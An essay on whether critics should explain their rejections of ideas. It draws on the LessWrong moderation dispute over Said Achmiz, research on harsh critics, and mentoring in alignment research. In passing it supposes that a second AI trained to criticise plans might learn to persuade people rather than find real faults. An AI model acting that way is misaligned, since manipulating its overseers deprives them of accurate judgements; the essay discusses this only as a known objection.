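Shannon set aside the meaning of messages as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", and bits don't measure usefulness either. A message is useful to a learner when it leads to a better decision.

Suppose the learner is about to spend 500 hours, roughly three months, on the idea. The result will be worth 1,000 hours to them if it works and nothing if it fails. At a 60% chance of success, the expected return is 600 hours, so they should go ahead. A critic who was never wrong would stop the 40% of projects that would fail, saving 500 hours each time, or an average of 200 hours per proposal. The same calculation for less reliable critics gives the following.

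| Critic | Rejects bad ideas | Rejects good ideas | Chance of failure after "it fails" | Average gain per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0 hours |
| Harsh | 98% | 60% | 52% | 16 hours |
| Careful | 98% | 10% | 87% | 166 hours |
| Never wrong | 100% | 0% | 100% | 200 hours |

The harsh critic's verdicts help the learner so little because they discourage many good ideas along with the bad ones. The careful critic gives the learner most of the benefit of a perfect critic, in a minute and without explanation. A clear early "no" from a trusted mentor could have saved Kwa most of the time spent on the side projects at MIRI.

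By this measure, the three extra bits in a reason are worth nothing if all eight possible flaws are fatal, because the learner should drop the project whichever one it has. They matter when some of the flaws can be fixed, as with the AI critic that needed a word limit.

The reasons for a rejection also matter for whatever the learner proposes next. A learner who has trusted ten rejections has avoided ten bad projects, which could have taken years. But without the reasons, their eleventh idea may well have the same flaw as the first.

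## Critics' effort and critics' status

On a public forum, people other than the author also read the criticism. An author who doesn't reply may seem to have no answer, and a critic may be writing to impress the other readers. LessWrong's users have argued about both possibilities for years, mostly because of one commenter, Said Achmiz.

Achmiz had commented on LessWrong since 2010 and helped build GreaterWrong, another way to read the site. He often asked authors for definitions and examples, and told them when their answers didn't satisfy him. In 2025 Habryka banned him for three years and explained why in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*. Habryka wrote that for about seven years he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year trying to get Achmiz to comment differently. On 30 May 2026 Zack M. Davis, a friend of Achmiz who also writes on LessWrong, published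 an 18,000-word reply, *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*.

### A one-word objection

Both of them discuss a comment that Achmiz left under Benjamin Hoffman's *Zetetic Explanation* (2018). Hoffman argued that a good explanation shows people how they could have discovered something for themselves. He used yeast as his example, starting with the energy that grasses store in their seeds, then the microbes that feed on it, and finally the purified yeast sold in shops. He complained that much teaching has little to do with how people manage their ordinary lives, and that his own chemistry lessons hadn't resembled the skills in time-travel or Robinson Crusoe stories. Achmiz quoted these two complaints side by side and added "Hm."

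Habryka cites this comment as one that seems to accuse the author of breaking some rule without naming it. Davis reads it as an ordinary objection, put rather elliptically, that Hoffman was wrong to use castaway and time-travel stories as a model of how people learn real skills because those stories are fiction.

That objection fits in a sentence, and once Achmiz spelled it out, people could argue with it. Vaniver, who now sits on the board of the organization that runs LessWrong, replied that such stories work as thought experiments. Someone who knows why a series of steps works can improvise when the usual tools are missing, while someone who has only learned the steps is stuck. Achmiz answered that the stories only show what their writers imagined would happen, and neither persuaded the other.

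Hoffman said that he didn't mind high standards. He would have been happy with a comment saying that two of his claims seemed to contradict each other, because he could then have corrected a misreading or changed a claim. Besides the sarcasm, he objected to having to guess what the critic meant. Other readers had to guess too. One looked through the thread for a good criticism he had heard was there and found mostly miscommunication. Achmiz replied that he had shown the post to several people elsewhere and that none had trouble finding his criticisms, which by then he had repeated in several ways.

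Achmiz's defence in the thread was that the person who proposes an idea should do the work of supporting it. He thought most critics would say nothing if every criticism had to take a lot of effort. He also pointed out that a short comment can help readers even when it doesn't help the author, by reminding them of something relevant or showing people who had privately noticed a flaw that they weren't the only ones. He recalled the joke about a repairman who hits a machine once with a hammer and charges $1 for the blow and $10,000 for knowing where to hit. But the repairman hits the right spot himself, while a critic who writes only "Hm." leaves the author to find it.

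Achmiz gave a better argument against his own comment than most of his opponents did. Ben Pace, a moderator, had spent hours reading Achmiz's comments and summarizing what he took to be Achmiz's views on criticism. Achmiz thought the summary distorted views he had already stated clearly, and concluded that this kind of interpretation is usually wasted effort. He wrote elsewhere in the thread that if someone doesn't mean what they appear to mean, they could mean anything, so there is no point in guessing. But an author who reads "Hm." has to guess what the critic means unless they ask.

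Later in the thread he also recommended an approach for critics who are only moderately sure they have understood a claim. The critic states their reading of the claim, then explains why it is wrong on that reading. Here the critic might have written, "If you mean that castaway stories show what real skill looks like, I disagree, because the novelist decides who survives." That would have taken less than a minute to write, and Hoffman could have replied that he meant something else.

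Very short objections can work between people who know each other and already share most of the context. Hoffman once sent Davis an email that quoted two passages from Davis's previous message and added only "?????". Davis thanked him for noticing the tension and explained it. When Davis later quoted two of Achmiz's remarks about the musical *Hamilton* back to him with "Hmm …", Achmiz took no offence either. But a newcomer who gets the same reply under their first post knows much less about what the critic might mean, and gets it in front of strangers.

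### Does it matter that answering takes longer?

Habryka's best guess is that a satisfactory reply to a critical comment takes about five times as long to write as the comment did. At that rate, four people who each spend 15 minutes criticizing a post give its author five hours of work. He didn't time anyone, and the ratio must vary enormously, but his argument requires only that it be well above one.

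He adds that the critic risks very little. If the author answers well, the critic can take credit for drawing out a useful explanation, and if not, the critic has exposed a bad idea. The critic can also leave at any point without anyone minding, while the author usually feels obliged to continue. Habryka says this imbalance is harmless among people who trust each other. Where they don't, a critic can wear down almost any author just by asking questions, however good the author's work is. He compares this to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with requests until it stops working.

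Davis replies that the ratio is logically irrelevant. Checking an idea is normally easier than producing one, so useful critics will nearly always spend less time than authors. An honest author should welcome critics' questions, because they either reveal a flaw or give the author better grounds for confidence. Readers can vote down bad questions. Davis also doubts that critics gain much standing by lowering the author's, since probing questions rarely get high scores on LessWrong and thorough answers often do.

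Davis is right that the ratio alone doesn't show harm. A breaker who finds a counterexample in ten minutes may give the builder a month of work, and the builder should still be grateful. The more important measure is how much of the builder's time goes on working out what the alleged flaw is, rather than on answering or repairing it.

Relying on votes to deal with bad criticism has a similar weakness. Readers can judge a comment like "your second claim contradicts your first", but when the whole comment is "Hm." they have to guess what they are voting on. Habryka also suspects that few people besides the moderators and a handful of very active users still vote once an argument is three replies deep, though he hadn't checked the voting data.

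Vaniver, replying under Davis's post, thinks criticism should have some downside for the critic. He was discussing Crocker's rules, under which a person lets others be as blunt as they like. If calling someone a moron has a downside for the speaker, people will mostly do it when they are fairly sure. If it has none, the person being criticized hears some true criticisms they would otherwise miss, but also attracts people who enjoy being cruel. Eventually there may be so much worthless criticism that none of it is worth reading.

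This fits Bayes' rule, which implies that a harsh critic's rejection is weak evidence against an idea because harsh critics also reject many good ones. Asking for a reason is a fairly good way to require effort from critics, because the extra effort falls mainly on those who are mistaken. Someone who has found a real flaw can usually name it quickly, while someone who has only a vague dislike of the idea may try to name a flaw, fail, and decide not to post. The exception is the experienced critic whose hunch is right but hard to put into words, and who would then keep quiet when a warning might have helped.

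### Ignoring the critic

Habryka says that it is usually not socially realistic for an author to avoid the extra work by not replying, and quotes a 2020 comment in which Achmiz wrote that an author who leaves simple requests for clarification unanswered "should be interpreted as ignorant". Habryka accepts that most people on the site don't agree with Achmiz. But most authors have never read the thread in which moderators rejected the idea, so they still feel they have to answer.

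Davis says the quotation is misleading. On the same day, Achmiz explained that the author didn't have to reply personally, since someone else could answer or link to an answer. In 2023 he wrote that people should feel free to downvote and ignore any comment, including his, if they didn't expect a productive discussion. Authors with enough points on the site could also ban him from their posts, and eight had done so. Davis adds that no rule can stop readers from treating silence as evidence, because it is some evidence that the author has no answer.

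The strength of that evidence depends on how often authors reply. Suppose half of all authors could answer a given question. Those who can't answer stay silent 90% of the time, and those who can, being busy, stay silent 70% of the time. Silence then raises the chance that an author has no answer from 50% to only 56%. If authors who can answer stay silent just 20% of the time, it rises to 82%. So the more a forum expects authors to reply, the more silence hurts them. Achmiz's principle would be a poor guide on a site where authors ignore most questions, but it would become more accurate if everyone followed it.

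Habryka has the same worry about his own silence. When Davis asked whether he could publish a post against the ban, Habryka wanted him to mention how much time the moderators had already spent on the subject. Otherwise, Habryka said, many readers would take the lack of a reply as some kind of admission that the moderators were wrong. A newcomer has more reason to worry about this than Habryka, who heads the site, because readers know nothing else about the newcomer.

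### Was the critic wrong?

Habryka reports two common opinions of LessWrong. Some people value it because it forces them to get their arguments in order. Others find it unrewarding because commenters tear apart some detail that the argument doesn't depend on and imply that the author is stupid. Davis notes that the second group doesn't say the commenters are mistaken. He argues that both groups are describing the same thing, because the only way to force people to improve their arguments is to point out the flaws in those arguments.

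This is a good defence of criticism that states its objection. An author may dislike hearing about a minor error, but readers are still better off knowing about it. It is a weaker defence of a bare verdict, because the author can't call an objection mistaken without knowing what it is. Habryka also describes a mistake that commenters sometimes make, which is to assume very confidently what the author meant and then sneer at that.

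A commenter under Davis's post thought that the two sides had different cases in mind. In one, someone points out that a sum in a proof should start from 1 instead of 0. The correction is useful, though the proof still works. In the other, someone says they need to fill their car with gas, and a listener objects that they surely don't mean to pour it over the seats. The commenter put Achmiz's famous comment on Hoffman's post in the second group. Davis suspected that many people who complain about uncooperative readers don't want criticism, and describe real errors as misreadings to avoid dealing with them. When the critic has stated the objection, other readers can decide whether it identifies a real error or misreads the author.

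The two men also disagree about how many authors Achmiz drove away. Habryka listed the blogger Scott Alexander among the authors Achmiz discouraged, but Alexander told Davis that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him. Another author on the list, Jacob Falkovich, wrote in 2018 that his bad impression turned positive when he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. Davis also found several authors who disliked the comments or wanted Achmiz gone, and one, Duncan Sabien, who kept a post off the site because of him. Habryka said that he would have made the same decision without any complaints from prominent authors. The claim that Achmiz drove away many leading authors is therefore poorly supported, though a list of leading authors wouldn't include people who gave up after one post.

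Only part of this dispute applies to verdicts on alignment proposals. Much of what Achmiz wrote consisted of questions, and an author can learn from a question exactly what is missing. He once asked an author who had mentioned some "really awful real-world cases" to cite a few, and the author could have answered with two examples. An author who is told "This won't work" doesn't learn what to add. Achmiz was also often questioning established writers, who could decide he was wrong with little risk because he didn't have the authority over them that a senior alignment researcher has over a learner. Two of the problems do apply to alignment proposals. A reply like "Hm." leaves the author to look for the objection, and the author is under pressure to respond in front of an audience.

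### Sneering

Habryka thinks criticism that leaves its objections unstated is also bad for its readers. His extreme case is sneering, which he associates with parts of Reddit and websites devoted to mocking other groups. People who sneer well never say what they think is wrong. Each reader fills in their own complaint, so a crowd can appear to agree without sharing a view. Readers enjoy feeling superior to the person being mocked, but they don't learn how to avoid the mistake.

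Suppose someone replies "This is hopeless" to a proposal to have a second AI criticize the first one's plans, and 20 readers vote the comment up. Some may think the second AI will learn to persuade people rather than find faults. Others may think it will miss the faults, or that nobody will know what to ask it. The proposal's author sees 20 people in agreement, though some of them would consider the others' objections easy to fix. If the commenter had named one flaw, the comment might have received fewer votes, but the author would know what those voters believed.

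Habryka doesn't put Achmiz in the worst category. He says Achmiz explained himself when asked, and that LessWrong is unlikely ever to become as bad as the sites he has in mind. He also worries about the opposite failure, which he calls the LinkedIn attractor, where people protect one another's reputations and say nothing negative in public. Many users told him that Achmiz was what kept LessWrong from ending up that way, and Davis thinks banning Achmiz makes that outcome more likely. A rule requiring critics to give reasons wouldn't have this drawback, because they could still be as negative as they like.

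### Do harsh critics look clever?

The claim that bare verdicts are a display of status assumes that harshness impresses people. The psychologist Teresa Amabile tested this in "Brilliant but Cruel" (1983), summarized in Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023). In two experiments, she edited *New York Times* book reviews to make them either positive or negative. Participants rated the reviewers' intelligence and competence, and judged the negative reviewers smarter. Because Amabile edited the reviews herself, the difference can't be due to better reviewers choosing to write negative reviews.

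Other experiments suggest that people use this effect, knowingly or not. The website Inverse describes one in which participants rated a film and then an essay. Those told to try to appear smart rated both lower than those told to try to be liked. In an earlier study that Progress Focused also describes, people became more critical when they believed their audience had a higher status than they did.

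That last result suggests that people are harshest when they feel outranked, not when they already rank high, so it doesn't quite fit the complaint about bare verdicts. On an alignment forum, the person with the most to gain from a crushing one-line reply may be a mid-ranking commenter who hopes senior researchers will see it.

Trying to look clever can also change how a critic sees a learner. Jarrett (2010), in *Trying to create an impression can alter your perception of others*, reports five experiments by Bryan Gibson and Elizabeth Poposki with hundreds of undergraduates. Each participant watched a short film and then discussed it over a webcam with another student, who was secretly working for the researchers. The researchers told half the participants to give a particular impression, such as being smart. Those who tried to show a trait thought the other person had less of it, even though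 they had exchanged only two remarks, lasting 15 and 8 seconds. A critic who wants to seem clever may therefore sincerely come to think that the learner isn't. Asking critics about their motives won't reveal this, because they would be giving their honest opinion.

Taking harshness as a sign of expertise can be reasonable. Jarrett (2009), in *Do professional movie critics evaluate films the same way*, describes a comparison by Jonathan Plucker and colleagues in which professional film critics gave the lowest ratings, amateur critics gave higher ones, and students gave the highest. Someone who guessed that the harshest judge was the most experienced would often have been right, but that doesn't mean the harshest judge was the most accurate. In *A Festschrift for Teresa Amabile*, Justin Berg proposes, with some initial evidence, that optimistic and benevolent judges may evaluate creative ideas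 more accurately than critical ones.

These experiments show that a critic can have a motive to be negative. They are much weaker evidence that critics leave out their reasons in order to gain status. Amabile compared positive reviews with negative ones, but did not compare explained verdicts with unexplained ones. A critic who names a subtle flaw in one sentence might well look cleverer than a critic who writes "this fails". Alignment proposals also differ from books and films, because most experts expect a first attempt to fail and negative verdicts are common.

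### Status, haste or an obvious point

The critic's motive and the effect on the reader are separate questions. Habryka says commenters are at least partly responsible for the hidden meanings that others consistently find in their comments. He suspected that Achmiz kept his judgements vague so that nobody could hold him to them. Davis thinks Achmiz was being polite, because Achmiz regarded personal insults as bad manners and kept to the subject. Davis objects that Habryka's rule would punish people for opinions they have taken care not to express.

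Status-seeking alone doesn't easily explain what is known about Achmiz. In the thread about yeast, he went on to explain himself at length, including in a 750-word comment that Habryka called great at the time. Davis also describes emailing him for help with a confusing passage. Achmiz said the proposed rewrite was still confusing, and he didn't change his mind when Davis explained a favorite analogy further. He gave tentative approval only when Davis cut the analogy. Davis is a friend, and other people had much worse experiences with Achmiz, but someone who mainly wanted an audience would have had little reason to give this help in private.

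Achmiz wrote so much afterwards that haste isn't a good explanation of "Hm." either. He may have thought the point was obvious. In the same thread, he warned about cases where a reader has misunderstood a writer but both believe the reader has understood. An expert who has seen the same flaw in 30 proposals could make a similar mistake by assuming that the author sees it too, and so leave out the reason without being in a hurry or wanting to impress anyone.

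When a critic doesn't name the flaw, the author has to guess it whatever the critic's reason, but the remedy depends on the reason. A critic who thought the flaw was obvious only needs to be asked. A hurried critic needs a quicker way to answer, such as a public list of common flaws, each with a link to an explanation. A critic who wants to look superior might not use the list however quick it was, because naming a flaw gives other people a chance to show that it isn't there. Haste was probably the main cause if bare verdicts became rare after a forum introduced such a list, and probably wasn't if critics kept writing "this fails" about flaws that were on it.

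An experiment could separate haste from status more directly. Researchers could ask experienced critics to review the same flawed proposal, give half of them three minutes and the other half thirty, and tell half of each group that senior colleagues would read their replies. If haste is the cause, critics with three minutes should leave out more reasons, regardless of who will read their replies. If status is the cause, critics should leave out more reasons when they expect senior readers, even when they have thirty minutes. If critics instead explain themselves more carefully for senior readers, that would count against the complaint, because it would mean that they expect to impress people by giving reasons.

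## The case for leaving reasons out

A critic who is hurried or vain may still be right to leave out the reason for a criticism. Some researchers defend the practice on its merits, most simply by arguing that there are too few critics for all the proposals.

### Too few critics

LessWrong's moderators review every new user's first post before it appears, so they feel this shortage more than most. In its March 2025 policy on AI-written text, LessWrong reported a growing number of posts and comments that looked partly or wholly AI-written. A moderator arguing with a user about the rules wrote "We are drowning in this stuff" and linked to 12 submissions from the previous 12 hours. The moderators spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming about a dozen submissions, or roughly 25 to 75 seconds on each. Spending six minutes writing a reason for each one would take 72 minutes, on top of the time needed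 to read each post closely enough to find its flaw.

Software now does much of the sorting of LessWrong posts. *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy* announced in March 2026 that the site would automatically reject posts that score above a threshold on its AI-text detector, even those by established users. First-time users may include almost no AI text. Shortly before the change, a user searched the public list of rejections and counted only about 12 posts that moderators had rejected by hand for AI writing in the previous six months, because the software had caught the great majority.

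Academic venues have the same trouble. SocArXiv, where social scientists share papers before publication, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to ease the pressure on its moderators (Cohen, 2026). The journal TACL also receives AI-written papers, sometimes several in a month from one supposed author. Reiter (2026) writes in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* that someone checks every suspected case by hand.

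SocArXiv didn't tell the authors it turned away that winter whether their papers were any good, but it hadn't claimed to know. Lack of time is a good excuse for saying nothing about an idea, but a poor one for condemning it. A busy critic can be just as open as SocArXiv by writing "I haven't read this closely", which takes no longer than "this fails" and doesn't send the learner looking for a flaw the critic never found.

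Moderators can also reuse their reasons. According to *[New] Rejected Content Section* in 2023, a LessWrong moderator rejecting a post ticks one or more reasons, and the site sends the author a longer standard explanation of each. Rejected posts appear on a public page, usually with the reasons. Authors who disagree can message the moderators or argue their case in public.

How much an author learns depends on which box the moderator ticks. An author rejected for ignoring earlier discussion learns that people have already argued about the topic and where to ask for the relevant posts. An author rejected for low-quality or introductory AI content learns mostly that the site has a high bar and that they should read more, which applies to almost any weak post. The box for muddled reasoning lists several possible faults, such as unjustified premises and conclusions that don't follow, so the author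 has to guess which one the moderator noticed. Moderators often add a more specific message, or write one instead of ticking a box.

These explanations address whether a post suits the site, whereas a stock reason for rejecting a common alignment proposal would have to name the flaw in the idea. Some critics have already written such reasons. When a reader asked under Wentworth's 2022 post why the ideas on his list were bad, another reader pointed to a series of short posts in which Wentworth discusses several of them. Linking to the right post takes a few seconds, so the critic's extra time, c in the formula above, is close to zero. Leaving out the reason is then worthwhile only if searching for it teaches the learner roughly enough to justify the effort.

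Published reasons can also help people who haven't posted anything. The new member who wrote *A letter to the Editor* set out to learn LessWrong's standards by reading the moderators' comments on rejected posts. So many of the rejections were for AI writing that the letter is largely about the rule against it. A public page of rejected alignment proposals would teach more about alignment if the notes on it were about the proposals themselves.

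The scarcity argument is stronger when a proposal is unusual, because no stock reason fits it and the critic has to think it through. It is also stronger when the author has done almost no work. Someone who had a chatbot write a post in two minutes may never look for the flaw, so an explanation may save them no time. In its 2025 rules, LessWrong asked established users to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted writing, which is 20 minutes for a 1,000-word post. A critic could reasonably want to see some effort like this before explaining anything.

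### Judgements that are hard to put into words

One commenter under Wentworth's post worried that researchers reject ideas for not being guaranteed to work, when perhaps no idea is, and that the field will end up with many abandoned ideas that nobody developed. Wentworth replied that something unforeseen always happens in a new field, so a plan that fails at the first surprise will fail. When a critic says "your plan fails in case X", the important point is usually that it fails in a broad class of cases like X. Newcomers often miss this and answer that X itself is unlikely.

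He also said that people claim not to know whether an idea will work when there is already plenty of evidence about similar things. Nobody has collected that evidence in a formal experiment, so it is hard to present. People then mistake an argument that is hard to explain for an uncertain one.

Wentworth is right that recognizing a problem is different from being able to explain it. A mechanic may be sure from the sound of an engine that it is about to fail, but be unable to describe the sound. However, the mechanic learned this by listening to many engines and finding out which ones failed. Alignment critics rarely find out whether they were right about a proposal for controlling systems that don't exist yet. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list by Yudkowsky of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, says in its 2025 version that the field of AI safety couldn't recognize real progress if it happened.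 If so, a learner has little reason to trust the field's hunches about what won't work. Yudkowsky presumably trusts his own hunches, but the learner can't check those either.

Another commenter told Wentworth that it is very difficult to reason correctly about these questions without experiments, and that researchers often dismiss ideas for the wrong reasons. The commenter's example was rewarding an AI for making someone smile. They agreed that this was a terrible idea and would probably fail, but said nobody had clearly explained the mechanism that would guarantee failure. The reply was that nobody in such a young field will prove anything beyond doubt, and that when an idea looks unlikely to work, most people should move on and leave it to one or two others.

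That is sensible advice about how to divide up researchers, but the researchers need to know how unlikely the idea looks and to whom. A critic with a strong hunch can say, "I can't explain this well, but I'd give it one chance in ten, mainly because it reminds me of an approach that failed before." The learner then knows not to spend a week searching for a decisive counterexample, and can ask about the earlier approach. Wentworth's hard-to-explain evidence consists largely of similar cases, so a critic can often pass some of it on by naming one. The comparison may not help, as Kwa found with Soares's remark about chess, but the learner can say so and ask for a better one.

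### Teaching learners to find the holes themselves

When Wentworth mentors people, he says very little about whether their ideas will work, because he doesn't want them to get into the habit of deferring to him. He wants them to look for holes in their own plans and improve the plans without being told. He thinks they should practise mostly with their peers, whose judgement they won't hesitate to question.

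Wentworth's trainees in the summer of 2022 played versions of the builder-breaker game and argued in teams, and most of them changed projects several times. He guessed that the programme saved the median participant about three of the roughly five years that people usually need to reach useful work.

Wentworth made one exception to his rule about feedback. For two days the trainees practised predicting what he would say about a plan, and on a third day they did the same with Yudkowsky. Wentworth described this as training a "shoulder John", an imaginary adviser on the learner's shoulder. He hoped that trainees who treated the adviser as a model of one particular person would kehis opinions separate from their own. Several times afterwards, when he disagreed with a participant, the participant replied that they had predicted his objection. Wentworth took this to mean that they disagreed with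 their model of him, though he admitted that it wasn't quite direct evidence of independent thinking.

Jan Kulveit was more worried about imitation. He suspected that alignment research had suffered on average from too many people training a "shoulder Eliezer", because doing so pushed them to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's concepts.

Radford Neal, a statistician, worried about mentors giving reasons. He imagined a newcomer who proposes A and hears that it won't work because of X, then proposes B and hears that it won't work because of Y, until they reach some idea Q that nobody has thought of. But Y might be mistaken, and the field might need someone who notices. A newcomer who has got used to the mentor's dismissals is unlikely to be that person. Wentworth answered that he wasn't proposing this, and pointed out that he gives little feedback.

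Another commenter said that a plausible explanation can make an error in the field's conventional wisdom harder to discover. This is probably the best argument that giving a reason can do harm. Someone who hears only "it fails" may keep wondering why, while someone who hears a convincing but false explanation may stop. Still, a learner who accepts a mistaken verdict will drop the idea either way, and if the critic never states the reason, nobody else can find the mistake in it. Neal himself wanted critics to share their reasons, but he thought newcomers should read them in papers, because a written dismissal is easier to question than a mentor's.

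Wentworth's practice doesn't support bare verdicts either. He mostly withholds both the verdict and the reason, so the learner has nothing to defer to. But a critic who writes only "this fails" gives the learner a conclusion they have to take on trust.

Saying little also works only if learners have another way to find flaws, such as the exercises and peer groups that Wentworth's trainees had. Without one, they may try to work out what the mentor wants, as Kwa did when he asked Soares which side projects he would approve of. Direct criticism does help some people. One reader said a conference conversation in which somebody played the part of Wentworth had helped turn them away from their bad ideas.

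The estimate of three years saved can't show how much feedback is best. Wentworth had no comparison group, he was judging his own programme, and his trainees had both the peer exercises and the intensive days with him. He suggested measuring progress by how often people switch projects, but warned that this measure would stop working if people aimed for it. The measure is also weak here because a learner who obeys every verdict will switch projects often too. A better test would be to give learners a flawed proposal that their mentor has never discussed and count how many of the flaws they find alone.

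### Mending one flaw and missing the lesson

Learners who hear about one flaw may repair it and think they are done, when the flaw was a sign of a deeper problem. The argument that critics should therefore say less draws on two dialogues about computer security that Yudkowsky published in 2017. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a security professional called Coral discusses with a philanthropist called Amber how to protect a file of passwords:

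1. Amber suggests encrypting the file. Coral objects that the computer has to keep the key somewhere, so an attacker may steal that too.
2. Amber suggests hiding the key in a different part of the system, so that the attacker has to steal two things.
3. Coral asks why she doesn't use seven keys in seven places. Amber finds this silly but can't say why. Coral explains that an attacker who can read two hidden places has probably found a way to read the whole disk, so the other keys add little protection.
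4. Coral's own solution is to store only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that can't practically be turned back into the original. The computer scrambles whatever the user types and compares the results, so it never needs to store the password.

Coral calls Amber's way of thinking "ordinary paranoia", meaning that she imagines an attack and blocks it. The deeper skill is to remove the assumption that made the attack possible. *Security Mindset*, a LessWrong reference page from 2022, warns that a designer could keep spotting flaws and patching weak points forever.

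But neither dialogue recommends withholding reasons. Coral gives Amber one reason after another, and although Amber never fully grasps the general lesson, she understands much more than she would have if Coral had only said "that fails". Coral does complain about people who won't look for flaws in their own codes and wait for someone else to produce an argument that satisfies them. A bare verdict wouldn't change that, because they would still be waiting for an argument.

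The second dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, is more pessimistic about advice. Amber wants Coral to give a few security tips to Mr. Topaz, who is building drones that buy and sell goods and seems unworried about how they could go wrong. Coral guesses that the odds against his drones being secure are 1,000,000 to 1, and that a few tips might improve them to 200,000 to 1, which would make his chance of success five times as high but still practically zero.

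The same improvement would matter a lot to someone who started with a better chance, since multiplying the odds by five raises a 15% chance of success to 47%. Coral's argument is therefore a reason not to spend time on hopeless projects, and it has little bearing on a promising learner with a flawed proposal. Coral also tells Amber that when someone in computer security proposes a new method, everyone traditionally gathers around and suggests reasons why it might not work.

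Coral tentatively advises people learning the deeper skill to write down a plan's assumptions as plain facts. "Nobody can guess the password" becomes two claims, that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. A 50-bit password is as hard to guess as the results of 50 coin tosses, which have about 1,126 trillion possibilities, so a trillion tries would succeed about once in 1,100 attacks. The trillion-try limit depends on how fast the attacker can guess. Coral assumes one guess per second on each connection, fewer than 300,000 connections, and less than a month of trying. That comes to about 780 billion guesses, and a critic can dispute any of these numbers.

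This suggests that critics can deal with patching better by naming the false assumption instead of one attack that exploits it. Suppose a learner wants to train a second AI to criticize the first one's plans. If the critic says "it will write very long criticisms", the learner may add a word limit and think the problem is solved. In the same time, the critic could write "you're assuming that people can tell a correct criticism from a persuasive one", and the learner would have to think about short, misleading criticisms too.

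Yudkowsky came closer to an argument for withholding reasons in the original 2022 version of *AGI Ruin*. He wrote that reading the list couldn't make anyone a core alignment researcher, because that takes the ability to write such a list "from scratch without anybody else prompting you". He had little hope of getting real alignment work out of people who had sat around waiting for someone else to give them a persuasive argument. In the 2025 version, MIRI dropped the passage about writing the list unprompted but kept his related complaint about people who think their job is to propose solutions and somebody else's job is to prove them wrong.

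A critic who names the flaw spoils any test of who has this ability. That is a fair concern for a mentor deciding whom to hire, but it justifies only a delay, since the mentor can say that there is a flaw, give the learner a week to look for it, and then explain it. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that withholding reasons develops the ability. He wrote in the same list that he didn't know how to train it into others, and he responded by publishing more than 40 numbered points for them to read.

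### Reasons that might speed up AI

A critic may also keep a reason private because publishing it could be dangerous. To explain why a safety method would fail on a more capable AI, the critic might have to describe how someone could build that AI. Conjecture, an AI company that works on safety, published its internal policy on such hazardous information in July 2022.

Concern about helping people build more powerful AI can explain only a small share of the verdicts given without reasons on newcomers' proposals, because the usual objections to the usual first ideas have been public for years. Critics can also often describe a failure without describing how to build the system that would fail. For example, saying "The second AI will learn to persuade people" would not help anyone build a more powerful AI.

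When the reason is hazardous, the critic can say that they have one and can't share it. A critic with no reason could say the same thing, so the learner shouldn't find the verdict much more convincing. But the learner would at least know that the standard objections are unlikely to reveal the flaw, and could ask to discuss it privately. Secrecy also makes mistakes in the critic's argument harder to catch, because only the few people allowed to hear it can notice them.

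### How one verdict has aged

The case for unexplained verdicts is stronger if experienced critics are usually right. Wentworth's verdict on training an AI to help align AI is four years old, so there is now some evidence to judge it by.

Even in 2022 the experts disagreed about the listed ideas. Evan Hubinger replied to Wentworth that he didn't think they were crazy or bad at all, and offered to make the best case for them. He agreed that nobody yet knew how to make any of them work. He would tell a newcomer that they were entire research topics rather than ideas for solving alignment. One reader found this distinction useful and said their own research ideas had turned out to be topics.

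A learner who asked both men for a one-line verdict would have heard "bad idea" from one and "reasonable direction" from the other. Their opinions were closer than those verdicts, because "bad idea" can mean that something isn't worth working on or merely that it isn't a solution yet. The difference mattered for funding, since another commenter said that promising people could get money to learn and investigate for a few months, but that anyone interested only in an idea from the list would need a really great argument to get funding for it.

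Many AI companies have since made automated safety research their main plan. That is weak evidence that the plan works, because a company that wants to keep building AI has an obvious reason to prefer one where more AI solves the problem. The experiments are better evidence. In Google DeepMind's work on debate, a trained AI critic helped a weaker judge mark mathematics problems. In the August 2026 experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, AI agents beat experienced researchers at devising fixes for known alignment failures, though with many more attempts.

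The agents succeeded about five months after a LessWrong moderator wrote that the models available then probably couldn't produce automated alignment research at all, and certainly couldn't do so cheaply enough. Even if that was true of those models, such a verdict can go out of date within months.

Wentworth's verdict of "bad idea" now looks too harsh as advice about what to work on. His reasons hold up better, because they concern work that nobody knows how to score, and neither experiment tested that kind of work. A learner who accepted the bare verdict in 2022 would have left a field that was about to become central. Hearing the reasons too could have led them to stay and work on the part that is still unsolved.

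## Separating harsh tone from missing reasons

The arguments for leaving out reasons don't require a critic to be harsh. Wentworth can keep his opinion of a plan to himself and still be friendly to the person who wrote it, and a critic who calls an idea hopeless can go on to explain why. Some people therefore think that complaints about "blunt criticism" confuse harsh tone with missing reasons. If they are right, learners who ask only for gentler criticism may get gentle verdicts that still lack reasons.

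### Rude but informative

Davis's *Lack of Social Grace Is an Epistemic Virtue* (2023) argues that politeness consists largely of hiding information that someone would rather keep hidden. A perfectly rational listener is never worse off for knowing more, so perfectly honest and rational people would have no use for politeness, and people who try to be like them will sometimes be rude. Davis calls a virtue "epistemic" if it helps people find out what is true. He accepts that lacking social grace is probably not a great way for ordinary people to live.

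His real-life example comes from physicist Richard Feynman's memories of working on the first atomic bomb. Feynman was a junior researcher, while Niels Bohr was so famous that other physicists agreed with everything he said. Bohr asked to see Feynman before talking to the senior people, because Feynman would tell him when an idea was crazy. Feynman told him that one idea wouldn't work and that a better one still had a "damn fool idea in it".

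But Feynman gave reasons too. He said that the first idea wasn't efficient, and he and Bohr argued back and forth for about two hours. The story therefore supports harsh replies that include reasons. Davis ends by asking readers who think a post looks lousy to say so, which they could do without giving a reason, but his own argument favors giving one. If information never hurts a rational listener, a critic who leaves out the reason withholds something useful, just as a polite critic does.

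Someone who declares Crocker's rules asks others to be informative without trying to be nice, and takes responsibility for any hurt feelings. Only the person receiving the criticism can declare the rules, so a critic can't use them to excuse rudeness toward a learner who hasn't. The recipient accepts rudeness to get more information, and a critic who just replies "this fails" provides little of that information.

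The blogger Elizabeth, who checks the claims in nonfiction books, wrote that "being easy to argue with is a virtue, separate from being correct". Critics can meet that standard in any tone, but they have to give reasons, even when their verdict is right.

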